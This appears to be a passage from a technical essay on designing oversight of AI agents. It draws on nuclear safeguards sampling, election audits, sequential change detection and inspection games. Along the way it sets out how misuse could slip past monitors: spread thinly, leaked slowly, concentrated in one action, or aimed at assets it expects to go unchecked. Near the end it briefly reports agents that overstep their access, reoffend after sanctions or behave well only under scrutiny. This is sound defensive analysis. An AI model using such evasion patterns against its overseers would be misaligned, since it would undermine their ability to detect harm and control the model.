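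Spreading a theft over several groups of items does not raise the chance of missing it above β. The IAEA manual works through an example of a fuel plant with seven groups, a goal amount M of 1,500 kg of uranium and β = 0.05. Inspectors check 470 of the 12,000 containers in one group, 475 of the 47,760 in another and far fewer in the rest. The manual then splits the theft among the groups in three different ways. The chance of missing the theft within any one group is often above 50%, but the chance of missing it in every group is between 4.3% and 4.9%. Each group's chance is β raised to the share of M taken from that group, so the chances multiply to β. The same would hold for an agent that spread its harmful actions over many kinds of asset, as long as the owner used the same M and β for all of them.

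However, groups have to be fairly uniform. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* studies what happens when containers in a group hold different amounts and a thief empties as few as possible. In a group of 100 containers that average 0.5 kg, the plan calls for 14 random checks. If four of the containers hold 2 kg each, a thief could take 8 kg from them alone. The checks would then find the theft only 46% of the time instead of 90%. A company that put all of its credentials in one group and used their average value would make the same mistake.

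### Election audits of unequal precincts

Officials can check electronic election results by recounting the paper ballots in some precincts. In *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest worked out how to choose the precincts when they differ in size. A larger precinct can hide more fraud. The researchers assume that nobody would dare to switch more than 20% of a precinct's votes. Moving one vote from the real winner to a rival changes the margin between them by two votes, so fraud in one precinct could change the margin by at most 0.4 times the number of votes there, a limit they call the precinct's error bound.

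They tested their methods on a 2004 congressional race in Ohio, in which 640 precincts had between 132 and 1,637 votes each. They assumed a winning margin of 1%, or 3,155 votes, and wanted a 92% chance of detecting fraud large enough to reverse the result. If all precincts had been of average size, a cheat would have had to corrupt 16 of them, and recounting 93 at random would have met that target. Because the precincts varied in size, the cheat needed to corrupt only the seven largest, and 93 random recounts had only a 67% chance of detecting the fraud. To reach 92% while giving every precinct the same chance of being recounted, officials would have had to recount 193 precincts and 95,155 votes.

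The first method of Aslam and colleagues decides separately for each precinct whether to recount it, with probability

p = 1 − α^(e/M)

where e is the precinct's error bound, M is the winning margin and α is the acceptable chance of missing the fraud. The largest precinct gets a 41% chance and the smallest 4%. On average, officials recount about 93 precincts and 50,937 votes, a little over half as many votes as before, for the same confidence. The second method draws precincts one at a time, with chances proportional to their error bounds, and puts each one back before the next draw. It needs almost exactly the same effort, at 50,402 votes.

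The formula for p is the IAEA formula in different symbols, because n/N is each container's inclusion probability. Monetary-unit sampling gives small items nearly the same inclusion probabilities as this formula, but not large ones. The inclusion probabilities for the $10 million accounts with $200,000 of tolerable error are as follows.

| Value of item | Monetary-unit sampling | Aslam and colleagues' formula |
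|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $20,000 | 30% | 26% |
| $66,667 | 100% | 63% |
| $100,000 | 100% | 78% |
| $200,000 | 100% | 95% |

Under the formula, the chance of checking at least one of two $100,000 items is the same as the chance of checking one $200,000 item, which is efficient if only the total matters. But the formula also leaves a single item worth the whole tolerable amount unchecked 5% of the time. Monetary-unit sampling is certain to check such an item, and seems better for critical assets because it adds few reviews if the list of those assets is short.

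Two practical rules from the election work would carry over to agents. When a precinct votes in several races that call for different chances of selection, officials use the highest, and a monitor could do the same for an action that touches several assets. If the required chance rises after the draw, for example because some districts report late, officials hold a second draw among the precincts not yet selected, with a probability that brings the total up to the new figure. For example, if an action was passed over at a 5% chance of review and the asset's owner later raised that chance to 50%, the second draw would select the action with a probability of 47%.

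### How many actions the harm takes

These schemes all depend on how many items have to go wrong before the total loss is serious. If a harm takes k actions, and reviewers independently examine each action with probability q, the chance that they examine at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)^k

Random sampling at a low rate protects well against small harms that accumulate over many actions, but hardly at all against a large harm done in one. If reviewers check a random 5% of actions, an agent that wrongly copies a set of customer records in 50 separate transfers has a 92% chance of having at least one transfer reviewed. An agent that leaks a signing key after a single read has a 5% chance of having that read reviewed, although the key may be worth far more than the records.

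The owner can also choose the detection probability first and calculate the rate from it. The table below does this for a company that wants a 95% chance of reviewing at least one of the harmful actions whenever they add up to $1 million. All the figures are invented.

| Action | Loss per misuse | Misuses that reach $1 million | Review rate | Actions per week | Reviews per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
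| Reading the main signing key | $10 million | 1 | 100% | 200 | 200 |
| Using a deployment token | $250,000 | 4 | 53% | 1,000 | 527 |
| Opening a confidential document | $20,000 | 50 | 5.8% | 5,000 | 291 |
| Changing a scratch file | $20 | 50,000 | 0.006% | 500,000 | 30 |

The company reviews 1,048 of its 506,200 weekly actions, or about 0.2%. If it spread those reviews evenly, each read of the signing key would have a one in 480 chance of being reviewed. Edits to oversight code would often belong in the top row. Copying model weights could belong in any of the first three rows, depending on how many transfers a copy takes and whether part of the weights is useful without the rest.

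The table assumes that losses add up. That is reasonable for reads of 50 different documents, but not for 50 reads of the same document, which do little more harm than one. The relevant k is the smallest number of actions that could cause the loss, even if an agent usually takes more.

The draws also have to be independent. If reviewers picked 5% of an agent's sessions and read each one in full, and the 50 harmful transfers all happened in one session, the chance of reviewing any of them would be 5%, the same as for a single action. Reading whole sessions does help reviewers understand what the agent was doing, so a company may want to sample both individual actions and whole sessions.

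Timing also matters, because the relation gives only the chance that a review happens at some point. At a 5% rate, there is a 28% chance that reviewers examine none of the first 25 transfers, by which time half of the records have been copied. If reviewers examine selected transfers a day later, they may discover the copying only after it has finished. When a single action causes the harm, reviewing it afterward cannot prevent it.

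Sampling by value has reviewers check nearly every key read, whereas the theory of expected loss would have them skip a routine read, because reviewing it costs $50 and is worth only $5. The $5 figure relies on the monitor's estimate that one routine read in a million is misuse, which nobody can check. Sampling by value doesn't need that estimate, but it makes reviewers spend most of their time on harmless reads.

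Automated audits make that affordable. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), auditing business agents cost about $0.0028 per action, so checking the 200 weekly reads of the key would cost 56 cents. The audit typically took 430 milliseconds per action, but took 1.9 seconds or more for one action in twenty. These figures come from a system that audited finished work and never had to stop a live agent.

*LatentRiskBench* recommends auditing actions with external side effects as they happen, and auditing lower-risk internal actions later or by sampling. This is sensible if "lower-risk" refers to the asset. But reading a key is an internal action, so a developer who sorted actions only by side effects would audit it only by sampling. The monitor should sort actions by the value of the asset first, and can then use side effects to decide how to treat actions on all but the most valuable assets.

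### Harm that reviewers fail to recognise

To detect a harmful action, a monitor must both select it for review and recognise it as harmful. The IAEA's current glossary distinguishes the selection probability, the chance that a sample contains a bad item, from the identification probability, the chance that the measurement shows it to be bad. The PCAOB likewise notes that auditors who examine every document may still fail to recognise an error in one of them.

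If s is the chance that a reviewer recognises the harm in an action, the chance of detecting at least one of k harmful actions becomes

1 − (1 − q × s)^k

At a review rate of 5%, if reviewers recognise harm half of the time instead of always, the chance of detecting at least one harmful action falls from 92% to 72% when there are 50 and from 5% to 2.5% when there is one. With these reviewers, reviewing every action raises the chance of detecting a single harmful action to only 50%. If reviewers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's study, who caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, reviewing every action would detect a single harmful action only about one time in seven.

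The formula also assumes that a reviewer's misses are independent from one action to the next, which is doubtful for low-signature actions. A reviewer who doesn't know that a certain storage bucket is public will approve all 50 transfers to it, not half of them. If misses are perfectly correlated in this way, the chance of detection over 50 actions is 92% × 50%, or 46%, and reviewing more transfers can't raise it above 50%. Giving some of the transfers to a reviewer with different information would help more.

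Nuclear inspectors divide the sample among tests of different precision. A quick radiation test shows whether a container is empty, a more careful one shows whether a substantial part of the material is missing, and a laboratory analysis can reveal a loss of a few per cent or less. In an example from Geist, a group of 200 containers gets six quick tests, three careful ones and one laboratory analysis.

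A company could layer its reviews of key reads in a similar way. A script would check reads against the release schedule, a language model would review a share of those that matched, and an engineer would examine a few of the matched reads in full, including what the agent signed. The script alone would have an s close to zero for misuse during a genuine release, however many reads it checked. The deeper reviews would check for such misuse in a small share of reads and show how often the script is wrong.

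With a fixed budget, the owner has to trade the number of reviews against their quality. If a harm takes one action, the chance of detecting it is q × s. Skimming every read with a 30% chance of recognising misuse detects it 30% of the time, while studying half of the reads with a 70% chance detects it 35% of the time. If a harm takes many actions, this product matters less, because either approach would almost always detect at least one of 50 independent misuses.

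## Theory of adding up small signals over time

An agent that opens one file slightly outside its task does not need a review, but if it does something similar six times, the six events together may justify one.

By Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratios of independent events multiply. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that an agent is misusing its access to an asset, and each event is 1.5 times as likely with misuse as without it. One event raises the chance to 1.5 in a million, and six raise it to about 11 in a million (1.5^6 ≈ 11.4). If a review costs $50 and prevents the loss half of the time, as before, the number of events needed to justify a review depends on the asset.

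| Possible loss | Break-even probability | Events needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 6 |
| $250,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 15 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 50 | 25 |

The value of the asset therefore determines how much evidence to wait for, but the effect is fairly mild. An asset worth a tenth as much needs only five or six more events.

Adding up small signals helps only if the warning signs come before the loss. If an agent could leak a signing key after a single read, a monitor that alerts only after six suspicious reads could be too late.

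### Wald's test and Page's test

A count of warning signs means little unless the monitor also knows how many steps the agent took without one. Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of the steps of an agent that is misusing its access and in 20% of an honest agent's steps. A step with the sign has a likelihood ratio of 30/20, or 1.5, and a step without it has a ratio of 70/80, or 0.875. An honest agent shows the sign six times in 30 steps on average. The combined ratio for those 30 steps is 1.5^6 × 0.875^24, or about 0.46, which is mild evidence of honesty. A monitor that counted only the six signs would send the agent for review.

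The sequential probability ratio test, which Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced, counts both kinds of step. It adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. In this example, each step with the sign adds 0.41 to a running total and each step without it subtracts 0.13. The test works as follows:

1. Choose α, the acceptable chance of flagging an honest agent, and β, the acceptable chance of clearing one that is misusing its access.
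2. Start the total at zero and update it after every step.
3. Flag the agent if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α), clear it if the total falls to log(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise keep watching.

With α at 1% and β at 10%, the thresholds are 4.5 and −2.3. The test would take about 136 steps on average to decide about a misusing agent and 86 for an honest one. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) explains that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, provided the observations are independent and all follow the same distribution. *AgentAssay* (2026) calculates that checking whether an agent still passes 90% of its tests takes about 109 trials with a fixed-length test, compared with an average of 52 with Wald's test if the agent is fine.

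Wald's test assumes that an agent misuses its access from the start or never does. But an agent might work honestly for a week and then read a malicious instruction on a web page. Wald's test would clear the agent after 18 steps in a row without the sign and end the monitoring. Removing the lower threshold doesn't solve this, because after 100 such steps the total would be −13.4, and the agent would have to show the sign 33 times just to bring the total back to zero.

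Page's cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, fixes this by never letting the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + log likelihood ratio of the latest step)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random numbers whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. The test detected the change after 60 observations. A threshold half as high would have detected it sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm long before the change.

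When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly log(1/f) divided by the average amount that each step adds after the change, where f is the false alarm rate per step. In the example, misuse adds only 0.028 per step. Allowing one false alarm in 10,000 steps gives a delay of about 330 steps, and allowing one in a million gives about 490. Reducing false alarms by a factor of 100 therefore makes the delay only about 50% longer, but an agent can do a lot of harm even in 330 steps.

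*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a running total on model servers that leaked data through their responses. The monitor compares each response with what a trusted copy of the model would have produced, and its threshold keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It detected the less informed of two kinds of attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams for each of four models, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. A rule that judged each token separately missed all of these streams and flagged every harmless one. Against a better-informed attacker who leaked data more slowly, the running total detected every stream in some settings and none within 250 responses in others. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that leaking data this slowly could delay the theft of a model's weights, but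 not of a small secret such as a password.

### Totals by session, agent, user and asset

The monitor also has to decide which events belong in the same total.

| Total kept by | What it combines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One agent's steps in one piece of work | Misuse spread over several sessions |
| Agent | All sessions of one agent | Misuse spread over several agents |
| User | All agents that one person runs | Misuse spread over several people's agents |
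| Asset | All access to one key, file or system | One agent's misuse among many honest accesses, or misuse spread over several assets |

*E-valuator* (2025) keeps a running total over a single agent's run, which is enough to predict whether that run will succeed. In network security, *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied sequential testing to remote computers that probe a network for vulnerable servers.

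Suppose 50 agents each read a key 20 times a day, and 20% of honest reads show a weak warning sign. The key's daily count of signs averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. If one agent shows ten more signs than usual, the key's count rises by less than one standard deviation, but the agent's own count rises from about 4 to 14, which is more than five standard deviations. If every agent shows one extra sign, each agent's count looks normal, but the key's count rises by 50, or about four standard deviations. An owner who expects both patterns needs to count signs per agent and per key.

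Javed and Paxson used a total of the second kind to detect password guessing by many computers that each made few attempts. They first looked for a change in failed logins across the whole site, then worked out which of the computers active at the time seemed to be coordinated. The owner of a key could similarly use the key's total to raise an alarm and the agents' records to find out which agents were involved.

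Multiplying likelihood ratios from different agents is appropriate only if the agents might share a cause, such as the same malicious instruction. If 40 unconnected agents each have a 1.5 in a million chance of misusing a key, the chance that at least one is misusing it is about 60 in a million. Multiplying their 40 ratios would instead give odds of 11 to 1 in favour of misuse. Calculating a total for an asset therefore requires a separate estimate of how likely coordinated misuse is.

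Adding up signals by agent or user requires knowing who caused each one. *Knowing Who to Watch* (Chivers, Clark and colleagues, 2010) simulated a network of 3,000 machines that produced about 150 false alarms a minute. Two of the machines were attackers, and each caused one suspicious event every ten minutes. The monitor could often trace an event only to a group of machines. A score that weighted each event by how much it revealed about its source picked out both attackers. Counting events failed because machines in large groups got the highest counts whether or not they were attacking.

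In Chivers and colleagues' method, an event that could have come from anyone adds nothing to any score. Agents that share a login produce such events, so giving each agent its own credential makes their scores more useful.

Each extra total also adds false alarms. A company that keeps all four totals and wants at most a 1% chance of a false alarm overall can allow each one 0.25%, but the stricter thresholds make every total slower to raise an alarm.

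### Abrupt and protracted loss of nuclear material

Nuclear safeguards have dealt with slow theft for decades. The IAEA's sample-size formula suits containers that inspectors can count, but a reprocessing plant handles plutonium in solution, so its accountants calculate a material balance. They take the opening stock, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what remains. The result would be zero if nothing were missing and every measurement were perfect. According to *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data* (Burr, Hamada and colleagues, 2015), the usual rule is to raise an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three times its standard error.

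This rule works for an abrupt loss. *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) models a large plant whose plutonium balance over each period of five operating days has a standard error of 4 kg. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 13.2 kg in one period. But a loss of 50 kg spread evenly over 60 periods is only about 0.8 kg per period, which is far too little for this rule to detect reliably.

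Avenhaus and colleagues compared several sequential tests over the 60 periods, including a CUSUM of the balances and a CUSUM of adjusted balances, which subtract the value predicted from earlier balances. Each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm over the full 60 periods.

| Loss | Detected by CUSUM of balances | Detected by CUSUM of adjusted balances |
|---|---|---|
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 9.4% | 99.9% |
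| 50 kg spread evenly over all 60 | 9.3% | 5.3% |
| 500 kg spread evenly over all 60 | 94.4% | 26.4% |

Neither test detects the steady loss of 50 kg well, because some measurement errors are systematic. That loss is about six times the 8 kg of plutonium that the IAEA aims to detect. A scale that reads slightly high does so in every period, so its errors add up just as a theft would. The results imply a standard error of about 154 kg over all 60 periods, whereas independent errors would give about 31 kg. Adding up more periods doesn't remove systematic error, but recalibrating the scale might. A monitor of AI agents also makes systematic errors if it misjudges the same kind of action every time.

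The adjusted test is poor at detecting a steady loss because it treats a constant shortfall as normal. When a loss began in the first period and lasted 40 periods, the tests on adjusted balances could not detect it until it stopped. An agent monitor that learns what is normal from the agent it watches would likewise fail to detect misuse that was present from the start.

The tests took an average of two to five periods to detect losses that came in two blocks and about ten to thirteen to detect a steady loss that began in period 21, counting only losses that they detected almost every time. Avenhaus and colleagues concluded that no test was best for every pattern and recommended using one test of each kind. Even so, Marvin Miller of MIT argued in a 1990 paper that the IAEA could not meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere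 Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

Studies of AI agents also suggest that running totals suit long-lasting trouble. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a monitor that tracks behaviour over time with a baseline that costs a fiftieth as much. The monitor's advantage grew with the time remaining after the trouble began. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) tested sequential monitors on recorded runs only four episodes long. The monitors raised no false alarms in 48 clean runs, but the paper concludes that over such short periods developers also need access limits and checks while the agent runs.

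### Correlated events, drifting baselines and old evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios overstates the evidence when events have a common cause. If an agent's login fails and its software automatically retries five times, the log shows six events, but they carry little more information than one. Treating them as independent makes a review of the $10 million asset appear worth $57, when it is worth about $7.50. Chivers and colleagues advise treating a closely linked chain of actions as one event. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues similarly record only whether each whole response crosses certain thresholds, so they don't have to assume that the tokens within it are independent.

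Baselines also drift. In the example with the warning sign, an honest agent's total tends to fall only while it shows the sign in less than about 25% of its steps. If a software update raised the rate for honest agents from 20% to 26%, their totals would tend to rise, and the monitor would eventually flag them all. Developers should therefore recalibrate after such changes, using behaviour they have good reason to trust. *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), which monitors training runs, requires its baseline to be fixed in advance rather than fitted to the run being monitored.

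The same limit applies to misuse that is subtler than the designers assumed. If an agent showed the sign in 24% of its steps instead of the expected 30%, its total would tend to fall, even though it was behaving worse than an honest agent. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that a CUSUM based on wrong assumptions can take longer to detect a change than to raise a false alarm. Averaging several totals, each designed for a different rate of misuse, reduces this risk but slows detection slightly when the original assumption was right.

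False alarms accumulate as a monitor runs. *Who Drifted* (2026) applied a common rolling test to two sets of data streams in which nothing had changed. The test raised false alarms on 75% of the streams in one set and 67% in the other. A test designed for continuous checking did so on 3%. Such tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm on one stream, but 10,000 agent sessions with a 1% chance each can still produce 100 false alarms. *E-detectors* (2022) adds that limiting this chance usually makes detection slower the later a change occurs.

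A monitor can limit the influence of old evidence by letting it decay. Suppose an agent produces one event with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 every week, and the monitor halves the logarithmic total each week before adding the new event. However long this continues, the total never multiplies the odds by more than 2.25, so it never justifies a review of even the $10 million asset. If the total instead takes eight weeks to halve, the eighth event justifies a review, compared with the sixth if there is no decay. Fast decay suits misuse concentrated in a few days, as much insider activity seems to be, but misuse below a certain rate goes undetected. Owners could use slower decay for critical assets, since storing a total takes almost no memory.

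Resetting the total to zero at the start of each session has a similar drawback, because evidence from separate sessions never combines. Resetting it after a review also discards too much evidence if reviewers sometimes miss misuse. If they recognise misuse half of the time, a review that finds nothing should only halve the odds. In the example of the $10 million asset, the chance of misuse would fall from about 11 in a million to 6 in a million, and two more events would justify another review, compared with six after a full reset.

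## Theory of monitoring an agent that can anticipate checks

The expected-loss rule and the sequential tests treat the chance of misuse as fixed, whatever the monitor does. That could be wrong if an agent, or a person directing it, can predict which actions reviewers will check and shift misuse to others. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone obeys rules that they would gain by breaking. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists arms control, tax auditing and fare evasion among the applications.

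*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a simple version with one inspector and one citizen. A crime gains the citizen g but costs a penalty F if the inspector is checking. A check costs the inspector c and earns a reward b, larger than c, if it catches a crime. If the citizen always obeys, the inspector saves money by not checking, and if the inspector never checks, the citizen gains by offending. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so both sides have to act at random. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing, the rates are:

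chance of a check = g / F

chance of a crime = c / b

Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty for misuse leads to fewer reviews and the same amount of misuse. If a review costs c and prevents an average loss of b when there is misuse, the misuse rate settles at c / b, the break-even probability from the expected-loss rule.

An inspector who can commit to a checking rate in advance does better. If g is 1 and F is 20, checking 5% of the time leaves the citizen indifferent, and checking 6% of the time makes crime a loss on average. A rational citizen then obeys, but the inspector has to keep checking even though the checks never find anything. A company that wants this result has to protect its review budget from managers who conclude from a year of clean reviews that reviewing is a waste.

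The timing of checks also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side can count the inspections as they happen. If a team can do 100 reviews a week and uses them all by Wednesday, it has no deterrent for the rest of the week, so it should hold some back.

### One check and three targets

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a policy and the other responds. In the security version, a defender divides limited resources among several targets, and an attacker who knows the policy chooses where to strike. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to allocate AI oversight. Police at Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the US Federal Air Marshals Service have used such games to plan patrols, and Kim and colleagues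 put the savings to the US government at over $100 million.

Suppose an owner has three assets, a signing key worth 100 and two others worth 10 each, and can check one of them each day. An opponent tries to misuse one asset and gains whatever the owner loses. Checking that asset prevents the whole loss. The opponent knows how likely each asset is to be checked, but not which one the owner will check today.

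| Policy | Chance of checking each asset | Expected loss if misused | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 66.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 66.7 |
| In proportion to value | 0.833, 0.083, 0.083 | 16.7, 9.2, 9.2 | 16.7 |
| Always the key | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 10 | 10 |
| Equalised gain | 0.905, 0.048, 0.048 | 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 | 9.5 |

The last policy makes every asset equally attractive. If v is an asset's value, q the chance of checking it and W the opponent's expected gain, then v × (1 − q) = W, so q = 1 − W/v. The three chances must add up to 1, which gives:

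3 − W × (1/100 + 1/10 + 1/10) = 1

W is therefore 2/0.21, or about 9.5. No other policy has a lower worst loss, because extra checks on one asset must be taken from another, which then becomes more attractive to the agent.

This policy checks the key more than in proportion to its value because the opponent's gain depends on how often an asset goes unchecked. The key is worth ten times as much as each other asset, so it has to go unchecked a tenth as often, 9.5% of the time compared with 95.2%. Checking in proportion to value leaves the key unchecked 16.7% of the time, which is too often. The small assets still need a few checks, because otherwise the opponent could be sure of gaining 10.

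In other cases the best policy leaves some assets unchecked. A fourth asset worth 5 would get no checks, because an opponent who expects 9.5 elsewhere has no reason to misuse it. If reviewers recognise misuse less than 90% of the time, the key remains the most attractive asset even when they check it every day, so the owner should use every check on it and leave the others unchecked.

The example also assumes that the opponent acts only once. At the company that sampled its agents' actions by value, the same method would use the 1,048 weekly reviews to check 99.6% of key reads and 85% of deployment token uses. Confidential documents would get no reviews, because one document is worth $20,000 and the opponent could still expect about $37,800 from a key or token. Value-weighted sampling gave documents a 5.8% review rate because it allowed for repeated misuse. Using the higher of the two rates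 for each kind of action would protect against both single and repeated misuse and require about 1,370 reviews a week, 31% more.

### Audit games and punishment

*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) adds punishment to the security game. Its main example is a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a chance of auditing each target and to a level of punishment, and an employee then chooses the most rewarding violation. Heavy fines can hurt the hospital even if it catches nobody, because fear of them can make staff less productive. The paper, which contains no data, provides an efficient algorithm that comes as close as desired to the best policy, and proves that this policy may leave some targets unaudited. A follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), allows for several auditors who can each inspect only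 certain violations, and sets a separate punishment for each target. Its experiments measured computing speed, which rose up to threefold for audit games, but not how many violations the auditors caught.

In the three-asset example, a fine can reduce the opponent's expected gain to zero on every asset. If the opponent pays 50 whenever a check catches the misuse, the owner can achieve this by checking the key 66.7% of the time and each small asset 16.7% of the time. On the key, for instance, a two-thirds chance of paying 50 offsets a one-third chance of gaining 100. A slightly higher fine would deter a rational opponent completely.

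However, an opponent who ignored the fine could cause an expected loss of 33.3 by misusing the key, compared with 9.5 under the policy that relies on checks alone. The owner of a critical asset should therefore check it less often only if they have good evidence that the punishment works. It isn't obvious what would count as punishment for an AI agent. Developers can withdraw its access or retrain it, but those measures may protect the owner without deterring the agent.

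### Prioritising database alerts

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied these ideas to a queue of alerts. On a typical workday, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center accessed patient records about 1.8 million times and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officers could investigate. Most alerts came from normal work, such as an employee treating a patient with the same surname.

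In the model, the auditor sets a fixed time limit for each type of alert and picks the order in which to work through the types at random from several options. Potential violators know the policy, and each chooses a record to open or does nothing. The chance of catching a violator is roughly the share of alerts of the same type that the auditor examines. Finding the best policy is computationally hard, so Yan and colleagues used approximate methods. In a small artificial test with four alert types, the methods came within about 1% of the best result while examining about 2.5% of the possible time limits. The best policy for one budget in this test started with the least damaging type of alert 47% of the time and the most damaging 53%.

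The researchers then used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's access logs and a public set of 1,000 credit card applications. From the hospital data they sampled 50 employees and 50 patients, and sorted alerts into seven types based on shared surnames, shared addresses and how close together people lived. They compared their policy with three simpler ones:

- choosing the order of alert types at random
- setting the time limits at random and then finding the best order
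- always starting with the most damaging type and working down

The game-based policy had the lowest losses on both sets of data, although the paper shows the gains only in charts, without percentages. In the hospital simulation, it deterred every potential violator once the auditor could examine 90 alerts, less than a quarter of the average number. Examining the most damaging type first did very poorly, because violators could predict which alerts the auditor would not reach.

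Whether that result counts against ranking actions by possible loss depends on how much the values differ. Yan and colleagues assigned violators gains of 10 to 27 for the seven types. If one check had to protect seven assets with those values, always checking the most valuable one would leave a worst loss of 25, while random checks that equalise the expected gains would leave 18.9. With values of 100, 10 and 10, always checking the asset worth 100 is almost as good as the best policy. Random checks therefore help most when many assets have similar values, and least when a few are worth far more than the rest.

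A monitor that raises more alerts can also make matters worse. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator that uses AI to detect violations by firms. In the model, partial investment in monitoring can cause congestion instead of deterrence. When the people who review the AI's flags have little time, its false positive rate matters as much as how intensively it monitors.

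### Should the weights be secret?

Blocki and colleagues argue that audits should work even when everyone knows how the auditor chooses what to check, just as a good encryption method is secure even if its design is public. The equalised policy meets this standard, since an opponent who knows all three probabilities still expects 9.5 from every asset. An owner who checked assets in proportion to their value would have more reason to keep the policy secret, because an opponent who learned the weights would target the key.

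*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies defenders who don't know whether the attacker can observe their policy. It proves that the best policy against an attacker who can observe it is also an equilibrium policy against one who can't, provided that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. A reviewer who can check any single action meets this condition. But the result can fail if the attacker can strike several targets at once, and it did so fairly often in the paper's experiments.

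The weights may still be worth keeping confidential, because they show which assets the owner considers valuable, and any mistakes in them show where protection is weak. Uncertainty can also be useful. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* models an AI agent that can't tell whether a task is real or a test, and argues that this uncertainty can lead a misaligned agent to reveal itself or to behave as its principal wants.

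That uncertainty is about the individual task, so the rate of testing can still be published. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026) make a similar distinction in *Blindfold*, where the rule and rates for auditing AI agents can be public but each random draw must stay hidden until the action is final. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also recommends random audits in addition to those triggered by warning signs, so that agents can't behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

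The owner should probably choose weights that would still work if they leaked, and limit who can read them anyway. If the owner wants random checks to deter anyone, their existence should be public, since people can't respond to checks they don't know about.

### Guessed payoffs

The numbers in these models are often guesses. Yan and colleagues call their own values ad hoc. They say this doesn't affect the comparison between policies, but later acknowledge that they don't know how sensitive the results are to the values. In their hospital model, a violator who would gain 27 if not caught, lose 15 if caught, and lose 1 either way by trying is deterred only if the chance of an audit is at least 62%. If the penalty were 150, perhaps because the violator feared losing a career, 15% would be enough.

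The owner can leave the opponent's payoffs out of the calculation. The equalised policy limits the owner's loss using only the owner's values, so its guarantee of 9.5 holds whatever the opponent wants. *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015) takes this approach and looks for the best strategy against any possible behaviour, rational or not. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, too, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on the rewards for violations. The drawback is excessive caution. If the owner knew that the opponent wanted only the key, checking it every day would reduce the loss to zero.

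The owner can also misjudge what its assets are worth. Suppose one of the assets valued at 10 is really worth 50. The equalised policy checks it only 4.8% of the time, so the worst loss is 47.6. With the right values, the owner would check the key two-thirds of the time and this asset one-third of the time, for a worst loss of 33.3.

A robust version of the policy uses the highest plausible value for each asset. If both small assets might be worth as much as 50, the owner checks the key 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, which guarantees a loss of no more than 40. But if they are really worth 10, the worst loss is still 40 instead of 9.5, because the policy moved checks from the key to the small assets. The owner would do better to spend a few days finding out what the small assets are worth.

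Kim and colleagues consider such estimates a central difficulty for AI oversight. They want the estimates to reflect rare, severe failures as well as average error. They also note that both the models and the people attacking them change over time.

### Agents that don't respond to checks

An AI agent that is just pursuing its task may not respond to a monitor. An agent that oversteps out of overeagerness, as Anthropic believes its own did, has no particular reason to prefer unchecked assets. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the study's 57 sanctions and went on committing crimes. Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and its written reasoning treated being reported as more conflict, not as something to avoid. Most of the other sanctioned agents also reoffended, and the median time to an agent's next crime was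 one hour of game time. One agent with an unusual profile can't show how agents behave in general, but Anchor is a clear example of punishment failing to deter. The paper concludes that technical controls on agents' actions are necessary where sanctions fail.

Checks that prevent harm still work on such an agent. In the three-asset example, the policies without a fine rely only on prevention. But a policy that assumes a fine will deter the opponent could fail badly.

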